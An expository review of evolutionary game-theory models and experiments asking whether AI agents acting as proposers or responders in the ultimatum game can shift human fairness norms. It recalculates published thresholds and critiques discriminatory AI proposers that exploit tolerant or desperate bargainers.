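# Can AI agents set norms in human bargaining? Evolutionary models and experimental evidence

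## The ultimatum game and what setting a norm would mean

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining experiment that economists use to study fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both take their shares. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982. Researchers have since run it in many countries, and some now use it to study AI agents. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) points out that software already does work in hiring, negotiation and regulation that people used to do. People who bargain with such software may change what they offer, what they refuse and what they call fair. It is an open question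 whether those changes would spread to dealings between people, and whether an AI agent would have more influence as proposer or responder.

### Rules, prediction and human results

Suppose the sum is 100 points and the proposer offers 30. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 70. If the responder rejects, both get zero, and there is no counter-offer. A responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer, since one point is better than none. A proposer who expects this should offer one point and keep 99. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium because each player's plan is the best available at every stage the game could reach, including when the responder has been offered a single point.

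People play quite differently from what pure self-interest predicts. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand, 2014) put the average offer at 42.3%, from 97 observations in 42 articles. The equal split is often the most common offer. Summaries differ somewhat on which offers responders reject. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2025) reports that responders in Western, industrialised societies reject offers below 20% about half the time and almost always accept 40% to 50%, while *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that about half of responders reject anything below 30%. Oosterbeek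 and colleagues also found that when experimenters ask responders to commit in advance to an answer for each possible offer, offers rise and responders become more likely to reject.

These figures do not hold everywhere. In some small-scale societies, proposers make low offers and responders hardly ever refuse them. In others, proposers sometimes offer more than half, and responders tend to reject those offers too (Vanderschraaf, 2025, *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?*).

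High offers could come from generosity or from prudence. The dictator game helps separate the two because the other player cannot refuse. Offers there are much lower than in the ultimatum game, though still above zero in most experiments, so fear of rejection explains part of the generosity. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) gives more direct evidence from a four-country experiment with 1,000 points at stake. In the United States, proposers offered 300 points 15 times and responders accepted only 4 times. Each acceptance left the proposer with 700 points, so the offer earned about 187 on average. By the tenth and last round, the most common offer was 500 in the United States and Yugoslavia and 400 in Israel. In each country, this offer earned proposers the most, given how often responders refused. Japan had two most common offers, 400 and 450, and the higher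 one earned the most. One student in Jerusalem who understood and followed the textbook prediction earned nothing, and afterwards blamed this on the other players being stupid.

So proposers, at least, adjust to the responders they meet. That is the first thing an AI agent could exploit.

### Why almost any split can be a stable convention

A responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest share they will accept. If every responder has a threshold of *x* points, a proposer who offers exactly *x* keeps 100 − *x*. Offering more leaves the proposer with less, and offering less leads to a refusal and zero, so *x* is the proposer's best reply. If every proposer offers *x*, a responder with a higher threshold gets nothing and one with a lower threshold still gets *x*. Nobody gains by changing alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The argument holds whether *x* is 5, 40 or 70. The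 game in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) has a pie of 40 units, a minimum offer of one, and 40 such equilibria.

Only the lowest of these is subgame-perfect. If a proposer offers slightly less than *x*, the responder is then better off accepting it. A convention of 40 therefore depends on responders who would refuse 35, even though they would lose 35 points by doing so. Human responders may refuse out of anger or habit, or to protect a reputation, while a machine can refuse because its designer programmed it to.

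A minority of responders who refuse low offers can be enough to make higher offers more profitable, but the size of the minority needed depends heavily on where the population starts. Suppose everyone offers 40 out of 100 and accepts 40 or more. Suppose machines that refuse anything under 50 then replace a share *f* of the responders, and proposers cannot tell which responders are machines. An offer of 40 now earns the proposer 60 × (1 − *f*) on average, while an offer of 50 earns a certain 50, so the higher offer is more profitable once *f* exceeds one-sixth. If the convention is 10 instead, an offer of 10 earns 90 × (1 − *f*) on average, and the machines must make up more than four-ninths of the responders before an offer of 50 is more profitable.

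The calculation assumes that proposers care only about points, have learned how often each offer fails, and cannot tell machines from people. If they could tell, they would offer 50 to a machine and 40 to a person, and the convention among people would not change.

### Three tests of norm-setting

A fairness norm is a shared pattern of offers and acceptance thresholds that people expect of one another and think appropriate. An AI agent is a norm-setter if its conduct shifts the norm that people follow among themselves. Evidence for this comes in three grades, and it helps to keep them apart:

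1. People change how they treat the AI agent, in what they offer it or accept from it.
2. People change how they treat each other as a result of dealing with the AI agent. This is carryover.
3. The change among people lasts once the AI agent has gone.

If an agent gets better offers for itself but people go on treating each other as before, it has bargained successfully but has not set a norm. This outcome is quite plausible, because people often cooperate less with machines than with other people (the "machine penalty"). Someone who already applies separate standards to the two has little reason to apply what they learn from bargaining with machines to their dealings with people.

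Carryover to offers between people is hard to establish. Experimenters have mixed programmed players with people without saying who was who. A proposer may then offer a human partner more only because the partner might be a program, without changing their view of what people owe each other. Experimenters can test this by removing the programs and telling participants they have done so. If offers between people then fall back to the old level, the higher offers were a response to the programs. If the higher offers last, people may have come to think the new split is appropriate or may just have got used to it, and researchers have to ask them to find out which.

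### How evolutionary models work

Much of the theory on AI agents and fairness comes from evolutionary game theory, which follows a whole population over time rather than analysing two strategic players. Each person in these models follows a fixed rule, such as "offer 40" or "refuse anything under 30", without reasoning strategically. They earn points with their rule and occasionally swap it for someone else's.

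The procedure in Song and colleagues' model is typical. At each step the computer picks one person at random, call her A, and a role model B from the same side of the game. It compares their average payoffs, π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub>, and A copies B's rule with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

The number β is the intensity of selection. When β is 0, A copies B half the time, whatever B earns. Suppose B earns 10 points more than A in the 100-point game (0.1 in a model that sets the whole sum to 1). A then copies B about 52% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 10, and almost always if β is 100. Weak selection (a low β) can represent people who cannot see clearly who is doing well, or for whom the game is a minor part of life.

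Copying alone would eventually give everyone the same rule, after which nothing would change. Modellers therefore let people occasionally try a random rule instead of copying. If this is rare enough, each new rule either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population stays in one uniform state for a long time before moving to another. With two possible offers and two possible thresholds there are four such states, and the modeller calculates the share of time the population spends in each over the long run. Researchers who say a model "produces fairness" usually mean that the population spends most of its time in the state with high offers and high thresholds.

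The models rely on the strong assumption that people learn socially in this way, and this kind of learning leaves out any sense of what is appropriate. The models can show how a convention shifts, which is a good part of what a norm is, but they represent approval and resentment only through the thresholds the modeller allows.

### Why fairness decays in these models, and what keeps it going

Evolutionary models of the ultimatum game tend to end at low offers unless something else is added. Nowak and colleagues show why with a reduced game that has only a high and a low offer. Suppose these are 40 and 10 out of 100 points, and every player acts in both roles. If everyone offers 40, strict responders, who insist on 40, earn exactly as much as tolerant ones, who would also accept 10. The mix of the two therefore drifts at random, and any stray low offer shifts it towards tolerance, because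 tolerant responders gain 10 points and strict ones get nothing. A proposer who offers 10 earns 90 if the responder is tolerant and nothing otherwise, while offering 40 always earns 60. Once more than two-thirds of responders are tolerant, low offers earn more on average and spread. Strict responders then lose points in nearly every game and disappear.

Nowak and colleagues propose that information about past deals can sustain fairness. If proposers sometimes learn that a particular responder has accepted a low offer before, and offer that person slightly less, strict responders earn slightly more than tolerant ones even when everyone is generous. This removes the tie in earnings that had allowed fairness to decline. The population can still become fair or unfair depending on where it starts, but with a little random change the fair outcome prevails in the long run. In their simulations of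 the full game, 100 players each played both roles about 50 times per generation, and proposers offered either their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller. When no one heard about past deals, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. As more players heard about each deal, both rose towards half.

In a model by Gale and colleagues, a small fraction of each population misreads the game and plays at random, and the outcome depends on which side has more of this noise. When responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, the usual offer settles at 9 units out of 40 in most of their calculations, a little over 20%. With equal noise it is 7, and when responders are a hundredth as noisy as proposers, it falls to the minimum of 1. Higher offers can last because, when few proposers make very low offers, responders who would refuse them rarely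 lose anything by it, and enough of these responders remain that low offers earn proposers less than higher ones. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be the noisier side because they lose less from their mistakes. A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, whereas a proposer who offers 1 when 2 would have been accepted loses 8.

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) simulated 100 players with moderate selection and random changes of strategy. Average offers were between 30% and 50% over a range of settings, without reputation or any difference between the two sides. Part of the reason is that a fairer type can earn more than a less fair one when the two meet. Suppose one type offers and demands 40 out of 100, and another offers and demands 30. When they play each other in both roles, the second type accepts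 the first's offer of 40, leaving the first with 60, but the first rejects the second's offer of 30, so neither earns anything more. Where random change is very rare and selection very weak, the most common strategy offers and demands one-third. More frequent change raises the favoured offer towards one-half, because proposers face more varied demands and need a margin of safety. It also lowers the favoured minimum demand. Rand and colleagues also asked 140 online participants how clear it was, in their daily lives, who was successful. Those who found it less clear offered and demanded more, as the model predicts for weaker selection. I would not rely on this result, because it is a correlation with one survey question in a game over 40 cents.

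Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt these models and found a serious problem with the two that rely on noise and random variation. In both, a person who changes at random is equally likely to pick any value in the range. These picks average about 50, while selection pulls towards zero, so random change alone pushes offers and thresholds up. When they replaced these jumps with small steps in either direction, average offers and thresholds fell markedly. Weaker selection can bring the averages back up to laboratory levels, but offers and thresholds then vary almost independently, whereas in real populations offers follow what responders will accept.

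Models in which refusing an offer only ever loses points also predict the wrong distribution of thresholds. They predict that zero is the most common threshold and that each higher threshold is rarer than the last. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments that recorded thresholds and found more of them between 25% and 50% than below 25%. In the journal version (2023), they conclude that the data contradict every model in which refusal brings no benefit, and that explanations based on commitment, such as the one by Nowak and colleagues, remain possible. Being known for refusing low offers can benefit a responder even though each refusal loses points. Proposers can learn who is likely to refuse from reputation, but people also pick up other cues.

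Nearly all of these models also make the questionable assumption that responders use only threshold rules, accepting any offer at or above some minimum. With five possible offers, there are 32 ways to decide which ones to accept, including odd ones such as taking 20 and 40 but refusing 30. Vanderschraaf's simulated populations most often ended at the lowest offer when he allowed every rule, but well above it when he restricted responders to thresholds. He thinks real people do confine themselves to a few natural rules, which seems right, but some of the fairness in the models still comes from restricting the strategies.

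Song and colleagues start from a human population with none of the remedies described above. Proposers offer either 50 or 10, and responders either insist on 50 or accept 10. Without AI agents, everyone offers and accepts 10 most of the time, whereas laboratory subjects offer about 40 on average. AI agents in the model therefore have to raise offers much further to reach 50 than they would among most people studied in experiments, and the human norm they work against is less firmly held.

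## A model that separates AI proposers from AI responders

Most evolutionary models of the ultimatum game have every player propose in some rounds and respond in others. In many real bargains, the two sides rarely switch roles, as when an employer offers a wage and an applicant accepts or rejects it. Song and colleagues therefore divide the population into fixed groups of proposers and responders. This lets them add AI agents to one group at a time and count how many are needed to make people fair. An earlier model, *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), assigns the roles at random.

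In this model, AI responders that refuse low offers influence people far more than AI proposers that are generous to everyone. When selection is strong, the fewest AI agents are needed if they are proposers that are generous only to responders who would refuse anything less. The difference between proposers and responders follows directly from the payoffs. However, some of the published numbers appear to be wrong, and the selective proposer's advantage depends heavily on the size of the low offer.

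### Two groups, two offers, two thresholds

The model has 100 human proposers, who offer 50 or 10 points (0.5 or 0.1 in the equations), and 100 human responders, who are strict or tolerant. The table lists the proposer's points first and the responder's second.

| | Strict responder | Tolerant responder |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Proposer offers 10 | 0, 0 | 90, 10 |

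The top row contains the same tie as Nowak and colleagues' reduced game: once everyone is generous, nothing in the payoffs favours being strict.

Each AI agent is either a proposer or a responder and never changes its strategy. A Samaritan AI always acts fairly. As a proposer it offers 50 to everyone, and as a responder it refuses 10 from everyone. Each player meets everyone on the other side, human or AI, and receives the average payoff from these meetings. People then copy others on their own side by the rule given in the previous section. They can copy AI agents as well as people, and this drives much of the result.

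The human population has four uniform states. In the fair state, everyone offers 50 and insists on 50. In the unfair state, everyone offers 10 and accepts 10. In the half-fair state, everyone offers 50 but would accept 10. In the deadlock state, everyone offers 10 but refuses offers of 10.

To find the share of time in each, Song and colleagues suppose that one person in a uniform group switches to the other rule. They calculate the chance that the new rule takes over the group instead of dying out:

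$$\rho=\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{99}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\frac{T^-(j)}{T^+(j)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *T*<sup>+</sup>(*j*) is the chance that the number of people using the new rule rises from *j* to *j* + 1 in one step, and *T*<sup>−</sup>(*j*) is the chance that it falls to *j* − 1. If neither rule has an advantage, the takeover chance is 1 in 100. Combining the chances for all possible switches gives the rates of movement between the four states, which determine the long-run share of time spent in each.

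Without AI agents and at a selection intensity of 0.1, where the chance of copying is close to one half, the equations predict that the population spends about 56% of its time in the unfair state and 32% in the fair one. At an intensity of 1 or more, it spends more than 99.9% of its time in the unfair state.

### Why the side matters

Start with everyone unfair and add *M* strict AI responders. As in the calculation in the previous section, their refusals lower what an offer of 10 earns on average, here to

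$$\frac{90\times 100}{100+M}$$

The expected payoff from a low offer falls below the certain 50 from a high offer when *M* is more than 80, or four-ninths of the responders. Human proposers then have a reason to switch to high offers, even though no human responder has become strict yet.

Samaritan AI proposers create no such reason on either side. A human proposer never meets them, so they do not enter a human proposer's payoff at all. Human responders do meet them, but strict and tolerant responders both collect 50. The strict ones still lose the 10 points that each low-offering human would have paid, so if *k* of the 100 human proposers offer 50, a strict responder's average payoff differs from a tolerant one's by

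$$-\frac{10\,(100-k)}{100+M}$$

Adding Samaritans makes this loss smaller, but no number of them turns it into a gain. They can influence people only by being copied.

Song and colleagues designed the Discriminatory AI proposer to fix this. It predicts each responder's threshold and offers 50 to the strict and 10 to the tolerant. Each such agent pays a strict responder 40 points more than a tolerant one, so the difference becomes

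$$\frac{40M-10\,(100-k)}{100+M}$$

In the unfair state *k* is zero, and a strict responder earns more than a tolerant one once *M* is more than 25, or one-fifth of all proposers. With 26 Discriminatory AIs, a strict responder refuses all 100 human offers and accepts 50 points from each AI, for an average of about 10.3 per proposer. A tolerant responder gets exactly 10 from every proposer. The strict responder's advantage is small at first but grows as human proposers become more generous. In the fair state, where all of them are generous, both types of responder earn the same from people, but the tolerant one earns 40 points less from each Discriminatory AI.

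The reputation model by Nowak and colleagues relied on the same incentive, with gossip about past deals in place of prediction.

These break-even points are for a low offer of 10, which is less than most proposers offer in laboratory experiments. Raising the low offer changes the ranking. The next table repeats the payoff comparisons for other low offers, keeping the fair offer at 50, and gives the smallest number of AI agents at which the fair rule earns the higher payoff.

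| Low offer | AI responders | Discriminatory AI proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 26 |
| 20 | 61 | 67 |
| 30 | 41 | 151 |
| 40 | 21 | 401 |

When the low offer is higher, proposers give up less by being generous, so fewer AI responders are needed. But strict responders lose more each time they refuse and gain less from each Discriminatory AI, so many more Discriminatory AIs are needed. The numbers needed are equal when the low offer is about 19. If people already offer 40, which is roughly what they offer in experiments, AI responders have by far the greater effect per agent. Song and colleagues make their main comparison at a low offer of 10, where the Discriminatory AI looks best.

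### Earlier versions in the prisoner's dilemma

Samaritan and Discriminatory AI come from *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), which models a different game, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Samaritan AI always cooperates, while Discriminatory AI recognises what the other player is about to do and does the same.

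The game has no separate roles, but it shows that AI agents can affect people both by being copied and by changing the payoffs people receive. A Samaritan AI cooperates even with defectors, who get the highest payoff as a result, so it promotes cooperation only because people may copy it. A Discriminatory AI matches whatever the person it plays with does, so copying it would not change that person's behavior. It promotes cooperation only by giving cooperators a higher payoff than defectors.

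Booker and colleagues separate the two channels in one formula. Take the chance that a lone cooperator converts a population of defectors, and divide it by the chance that a lone defector converts a population of cooperators. The result is a copying factor multiplied by a payoff factor. With 100 people and *M* Samaritans, the copying factor is

$$\frac{(99+M)!}{99!\,M!}$$

This equals 100 for a single Samaritan and more than 40 trillion for ten. Permanent role models have such a large effect because they are still there when the cooperative rule is about to die out, and their advantage accumulates over every step from one convert to 99. The copying factor does not depend on the intensity of selection, whereas the payoff factor grows exponentially with it, so Samaritans do better when selection is weak and Discriminatory AI does better when it is strong. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot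 Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, reached the same conclusion.

Strict AI responders in the ultimatum game affect humans through both channels at once. They change human proposers' payoffs by refusing low offers, and they act as role models for human responders, whose copying factor is the same as the one above.

### What Song and colleagues report

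Song and colleagues find that at an intensity of 0.1, one AI responder is enough to make both human groups fair. One Samaritan proposer leads to high offers, but human responders become strict only part of the time. This fits the payoffs, because responders' thresholds drift at random once all offers are 50. At an intensity of 1, even 14 Samaritan proposers lead only to the half-fair state.

At an intensity of 100, Samaritan proposers have no effect on either side. Fairness requires about 58 AI responders, compared with about 8 Discriminatory proposers. Song and colleagues also report that Samaritans in the two roles are interchangeable at this intensity. The population becomes fair when their total reaches 58, so 20 responders and 38 proposers would work as well as 58 responders.

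The researchers then varied the high offer from 40 to 60, the low offer from 10 to 30, the number of agents from 0 to 100, and the intensity over the same four values. With Samaritans, the population was almost always fair in about 88% of settings and mostly unfair in about 10%. With Discriminatory AI, it was almost always fair in about 50% of settings.

The 88% and 50% figures are not directly comparable, because the Samaritan settings vary the number of AI responders as well as AI proposers, while the Discriminatory settings have no AI responders. In the Samaritan settings, all but one of the 21 values for the number of AI responders are above zero, so much of the 88% is due to the responders. When Song and colleagues averaged over all the Samaritan settings, the fair state's share rose from roughly 0.3 with no AI responders to 1 with many, but only from about 0.85 to 0.95 as the number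 of AI proposers increased.

One of their explanations also conflicts with the payoff table. They find that fairness becomes rarer as the low offer rises, and suggest that a higher low offer makes unfairness more rewarding for the proposer. But a proposer who offers 20 keeps 80, less than the 90 left after offering 10. The tolerant responder is the one who gains, which makes it harder for strictness to get started.

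### Recalculating the thresholds

This table shows the smallest number of AI agents needed for the population to spend at least 90% of the time in the fair state, for offers of 50 and 10. The figures are this reference's own calculations from the published equations, which are simple enough to check by hand.

| Intensity of selection | Fair share without AI | AI responders | Discriminatory AI proposers |
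|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 1 | more than 100 |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | near zero | 20 | 13 |
| 100 | near zero | 76 | 13 |

At weak selection, the calculation reproduces the takeover chances that Song and colleagues report (0.32, 0.2 and 0.16), so it uses the same equations. It also reproduces their finding that a single AI responder is enough at an intensity of 0.1, where the fair state's share rises to 98%. Discriminatory AI does less well there than their summary suggests, since even 100 agents raise the share only to about 86%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, permanent role models do better under weak selection and targeted payoffs do better under strong selection.

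At an intensity of 100, the calculation disagrees with the published results. With *M* AI responders and no AI proposers, the time in the fair state divided by the time in the unfair state is very nearly

$$\frac{(99+M)!}{99!\,M!}\;\exp\!\left[-9900\left(\frac{90}{100+M}-0.5\right)\right]$$

The first factor comes from responders copying the AI, and the second from proposers' payoffs. The ratio is about 10<sup>−11</sup> with 75 AI responders and about 90 with 76, so one extra AI responder switches the population from almost always unfair to about 99% fair. With 58, the unfair state should still be about 10<sup>255</sup> times as likely as the fair one.

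The figure of 58 may come from numerical overflow. Computers usually store numbers in double precision, which cannot hold values above about *e*<sup>709.8</sup>. The takeover formula for high offers contains a sum whose largest term is about *e*<sup>725</sup> with 57 AI responders and *e*<sup>689</sup> with 58. A program that computed this sum directly would get infinity with 57 responders, so it would put the chance of leaving the unfair state at exactly zero. With 58, it would put that chance at a tiny positive number.

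A tiny positive chance should not be enough to make the population fair, so something else would have to go wrong. The chance of leaving the fair state is also tiny, about 10<sup>−44</sup>. When a computer subtracts either number from 1, it rounds the result to 1, so both states look permanent. A standard routine for finding long-run shares could then return either one. This explanation is a guess, because Song and colleagues do not appear to have published their code or a correction.

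The same problem could affect the Discriminatory result. The equations put that switch at 13 agents instead of 8. The overflow limit falls between 6 and 7, which is close to the published figure but does not match it.

Overflow does not explain the claimed trade-off between the two roles, because with 20 AI responders and 38 AI proposers the largest term is about *e*<sup>2397</sup>, far beyond the limit. The payoffs do not explain it either, because a human proposer's payoff does not depend on the number of AI proposers. Samaritan proposers can help only as role models, and at this selection intensity they help very little. Adding 38 of them lowers the number of AI responders needed from 76 to 74. When selection is strong, the published equations give almost no support to the advice to mix the two types in order to use fewer agents.

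None of this affects the ranking by break-even, which can be calculated from the payoff table alone. For a low offer of 10, break-even takes 26 Discriminatory proposers or 81 AI responders, and no number of Samaritan proposers is enough.

### The long run can be very long

The recalculated thresholds of 76 and 13 are below the break-evens of 81 and 26 because long-run shares depend on how hard it is to leave each state compared with the other. A population can spend nearly all its time in the fair state even if it hardly ever gets there, provided it leaves even more rarely. With 76 AI responders at an intensity of 100, a proposer who tries a high offer in the unfair state has about a 1 in 10<sup>49</sup> chance of converting the rest. With 13 Discriminatory proposers, a strict responder's chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>. These chances are too small for either change to happen in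 a real population within any realistic time.

Change is quick just above the break-evens. With 81 AI responders, the first human proposer to try a high offer converts all the other proposers about 24% of the time. With 26 Discriminatory proposers, the first strict responder converts all the other responders about 27% of the time. The break-evens are the better guide to what would happen in a realistic period under strong selection.

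The four-state method has a related weakness when AI agents can be copied. It treats a group of tolerant people as stuck until somebody changes at random, but if a strict AI responder is present, one of them can copy it. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, analysed two-strategy games in which some players, the "zealots", never change. If all the zealots use the same strategy, that strategy always takes over eventually, even if it is a losing one and there is only one zealot. Takeover is fast when selection is weak enough, whatever the payoffs, but otherwise the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the population. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) also reports that, with 100 players, takeover took too long to simulate when there were few zealots.

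Applied to this model, the argument implies that if random changes are rare enough, one strict AI responder eventually makes all human responders strict at any intensity of selection, and proposers then follow. At an intensity of 100, however, the expected wait is at least 10^400 steps. Whether one AI responder is enough therefore depends on how rare random changes are and how long people have, neither of which can be determined from a long-run share.

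### How much depends on people copying the AI

At weak selection, adding one AI responder raises the fair state's share from 32% to 98%, almost entirely because people copy it. If people copied only other people and everything else stayed the same, the share would stay at 32%. One machine among 101 responders lowers the average earnings from a low offer only from 90 to about 89. So the AI responder hardly enforces anything at weak selection, although Song and colleagues present it as a norm-enforcer.

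Under strong selection, enforcement by AI responders affects only human proposers. If people again copy only people, and there are more than 80 AI responders, human proposers would all offer 50. Human responders would then earn 50 whatever their threshold, so their thresholds would drift, and they would be uniformly strict only about half the time. A fairness norm, as defined earlier, includes both offers and thresholds, and here the AI responders would sustain only the offers.

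*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows that this assumption matters in other games too. It compares a copying rule that lets people imitate AI agents with a standard one (replicator dynamics) that does not. Under replicator dynamics, the agents have little effect on the outcome in games where one strategy is always best.

It is hard to say how often people would copy an AI responder. The model assumes they compare their own earnings with the AI's, but people seldom see how much a company's negotiating software earns, and they may not think of it as being in the same position as them. Zimmaro and colleagues considered people who can tell which players are AI agents. They found more cooperation when people ignored the AI's earnings, because an unconditional cooperator earns little and people who compare earnings are less likely to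 copy it. Strict AI responders have the same problem, because they earn nothing in an unfair population.

Discriminatory AI can work even if no one copies it, and copying can undermine it. Song and colleagues assume that how often human proposers see such an agent as generous matches how often it meets a strict responder. In a fully tolerant population, it offers 10 to everyone, so proposers who copy it learn to make low offers.

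Song and colleagues also suggest that AI responders work by exploiting disadvantageous inequity aversion, people's dislike of getting less than others. The model doesn't include this dislike. Its human responders consider only their own payoff, and they always earn more by accepting a low offer than by rejecting it. If real people do resent low offers, they already demand more than the people in the model, and adding AI responders would have less effect.

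The third test of norm-setting is whether a change lasts once the AI has gone. Song and colleagues did not simulate removal, but their equations imply that the change would eventually disappear. Once the AI agents leave a fair population, strictness no longer has any advantage. Each tolerant newcomer then has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the responders, and once most responders are tolerant, low offers earn more and spread. At an intensity of 1 or more, the population ends up unfair more than 99.9% of the time, just as if the agents had never been there. So in this model, the agents' effect on how people treat each other lasts only until drift reverses it after they leave.

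### Telling machines from people, and reading them correctly

Human proposers in the model make the same offer to everyone. If they could tell machines from people, they could keep their high offers for the machines, and the break-even of 81 would no longer apply. The machine penalty suggests that people often treat machines and people differently, although *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which AI agents with a fair persona escaped it. Disclosure would weaken the Discriminatory AI's influence less, because this AI influences responders through what it pays them. That influence would still depend on responders applying the same threshold to machines and people. A responder who held out for 50 from machines but accepted 10 from people would earn the most, and human proposers would have no reason to change their offers.

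Discriminatory AI also has to know each responder's threshold before making an offer. Song and colleagues assume it never makes a mistake, and they mention past behaviour, emotion recognition, personality prediction and reputation scores as possible ways to predict thresholds. Suppose instead that the AI mistakes a strict responder for a tolerant one, or the reverse, with equal probability. Some strict people then get offers they refuse, and some tolerant people get 50. In the payoff comparison with a low offer of 10, the number of agents needed for strict responders to earn more than tolerant ones rises from 26 with no errors to 33 with 10% errors, 46 with 20% and 77 with 30%. At about 44% errors, no number is enough. With 30% errors, discriminatory AI thus has little advantage over AI responders, which do not have to predict anything.

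### Fixed roles, single meetings and equal mixing

The model's main novelty is that people keep one role, but laboratory evidence does not fit its starting point very well. *More Than Opinions* (2025), a modelling paper, describes earlier experiments in which people who kept one role settled on fair offers of about 45%, whereas people who played both roles moved towards low offers. In Song and colleagues' model, people with fixed roles are almost always unfair unless selection is very weak. If the experiments are a good guide, a workforce of permanent proposers and responders would begin much closer to fairness than the model assumes. In that range, fewer AI responders are needed, but many more Discriminatory proposers.

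A strict AI responder acts rather like a permanent source of the responder noise that kept offers up in Gale and colleagues' model, except that it always errs towards refusing.

The model also leaves out repeated dealings between the same partners. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) uses a similar pair of populations and a similar choice between high and low offers, but its players meet the same partner repeatedly and can respond to what happened last time. Two conditional players can keep each other fair without any AI. If a conditional player meets a partner who is always unfair, the pair settles into low offers after the first round. An employee who negotiates with the same employer every year is closer to this situation than to Song and colleagues' anonymous single meetings, and an AI agent might add little to the pressure to be fair that the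 relationship already provides.

Everyone in the model also meets everyone on the other side equally often. Song and colleagues leave networks for later work. Booker and colleagues tested the prisoner's dilemma on a grid and on a network in which a few players have very many connections. Samaritans again promoted cooperation mainly when selection was weak. However, Booker and colleagues placed the AI agents at random, and they note that putting them in the best-connected positions could change the outcome drastically. In a labour market, a few large employers or a widely used negotiating service would hold such positions, so counting the agents would probably be a poor way to measure their influence.

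### Who pays for the change

AI proposers and AI responders impose the losses from moving to a fair norm on different people. With AI responders, proposers who make low offers lose out. When an unfair population includes 81 AI responders, 81 out of every 181 low offers fail, and a low-offering proposer's average falls from 90 points to just under 50. The AI responders, or whoever they bargain for, also get nothing when they refuse. Each refusal destroys 100 points that the two parties could have shared, though these losses end once offers are fair.

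A Discriminatory AI puts pressure on people who accept low offers. It offers 10 and keeps 90 when it meets a tolerant responder, and it keeps 50 when it meets a strict one. Song and colleagues describe this as a kind of sanction on tolerance. A selfish proposer with perfect information would do the same, since 10 is the lower of the two offers and a tolerant responder will accept it. The AI's owner earns more as long as people remain tolerant, and so has a financial interest in the intervention failing.

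This AI proposer need not leave tolerant people worse off, since it offers them the same 10 they were already getting from everyone. If enough people become strict, human proposers start to offer 50, and everyone eventually receives that amount. A Samaritan proposer treats everyone equally from the start but, under strong selection, does not change how people treat each other.

This defence assumes that tolerance is a habit people can drop once they see that strictness pays, as it always is in the model. Outside the model, someone may accept a low wage because the rent is due. If that person cannot afford to refuse, an agent that detects this and lowers its offer exploits a weak bargaining position without changing the norm. The case for Discriminatory AI as a fair means is therefore weakest for the people a fairness norm would help most. A strict AI responder can shift proposers' behaviour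 without finding out who is desperate, and for low offers of 20 or more, fewer agents are needed to make fairness pay.

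## Models in which AI agents play both roles or bargain in groups

Song and colleagues keep each AI agent in one role, but several other models let the same agent propose and respond, as software that negotiates on either side of a deal would. The most detailed is *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, a preprint by Theodor Cimpeanu and Alexander Stewart. In their model, a minority of AI agents can raise the split that people use among themselves, but mainly when people already start close to the split the agents aim for. The agents can also cause people to refuse each other's offers altogether. Other models need far fewer agents to change how people bargain, largely because they make different assumptions about whom people copy and how the population bargains at the start.

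### Graded refusals and tailored offers

Each person in Cimpeanu and Stewart's model has an offer *p* and an acceptance threshold *q*, and is equally likely to play either role. People copy other people who earn more, but never the AI agents. Occasionally someone changes *p* or *q* by a small step (half a point out of 100 in the simulations).

As responders, the AI agents have no sharp cut-off. They accept an offer *p* with probability

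$$f(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta(p_c-p)}}$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the target, the offer the AI agents accept half the time, and θ sets how steeply their acceptance rate rises around it. (The equations write 25 points as 0.25.) As proposers, the agents estimate each person's threshold and offer that amount, so someone who insists on 30 points gets 30. This is the Discriminatory AI's method on a continuous scale, and it means people who demand more always earn more from the AI.

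### Three outcomes

Cimpeanu and Stewart start with a population in which everyone has the same *p* and *q*, and ask whether someone who changes slightly would earn more. Writing γ for the share of a person's interactions that are with AI agents, they find three places where the population can settle:

1. Fairness spreads. Offers and thresholds both settle at a level *r* that satisfies

$$(1-r)f'(r)=f(r)+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

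2. Nothing changes. Offers and thresholds stay at zero, as they would without AI agents.

3. People deal fairly with AI agents but refuse each other's offers. Thresholds rise to the maximum, while offers settle at a level *p*\* that satisfies

$$(1-p^*)f'(p^*)=f(p^*)$$

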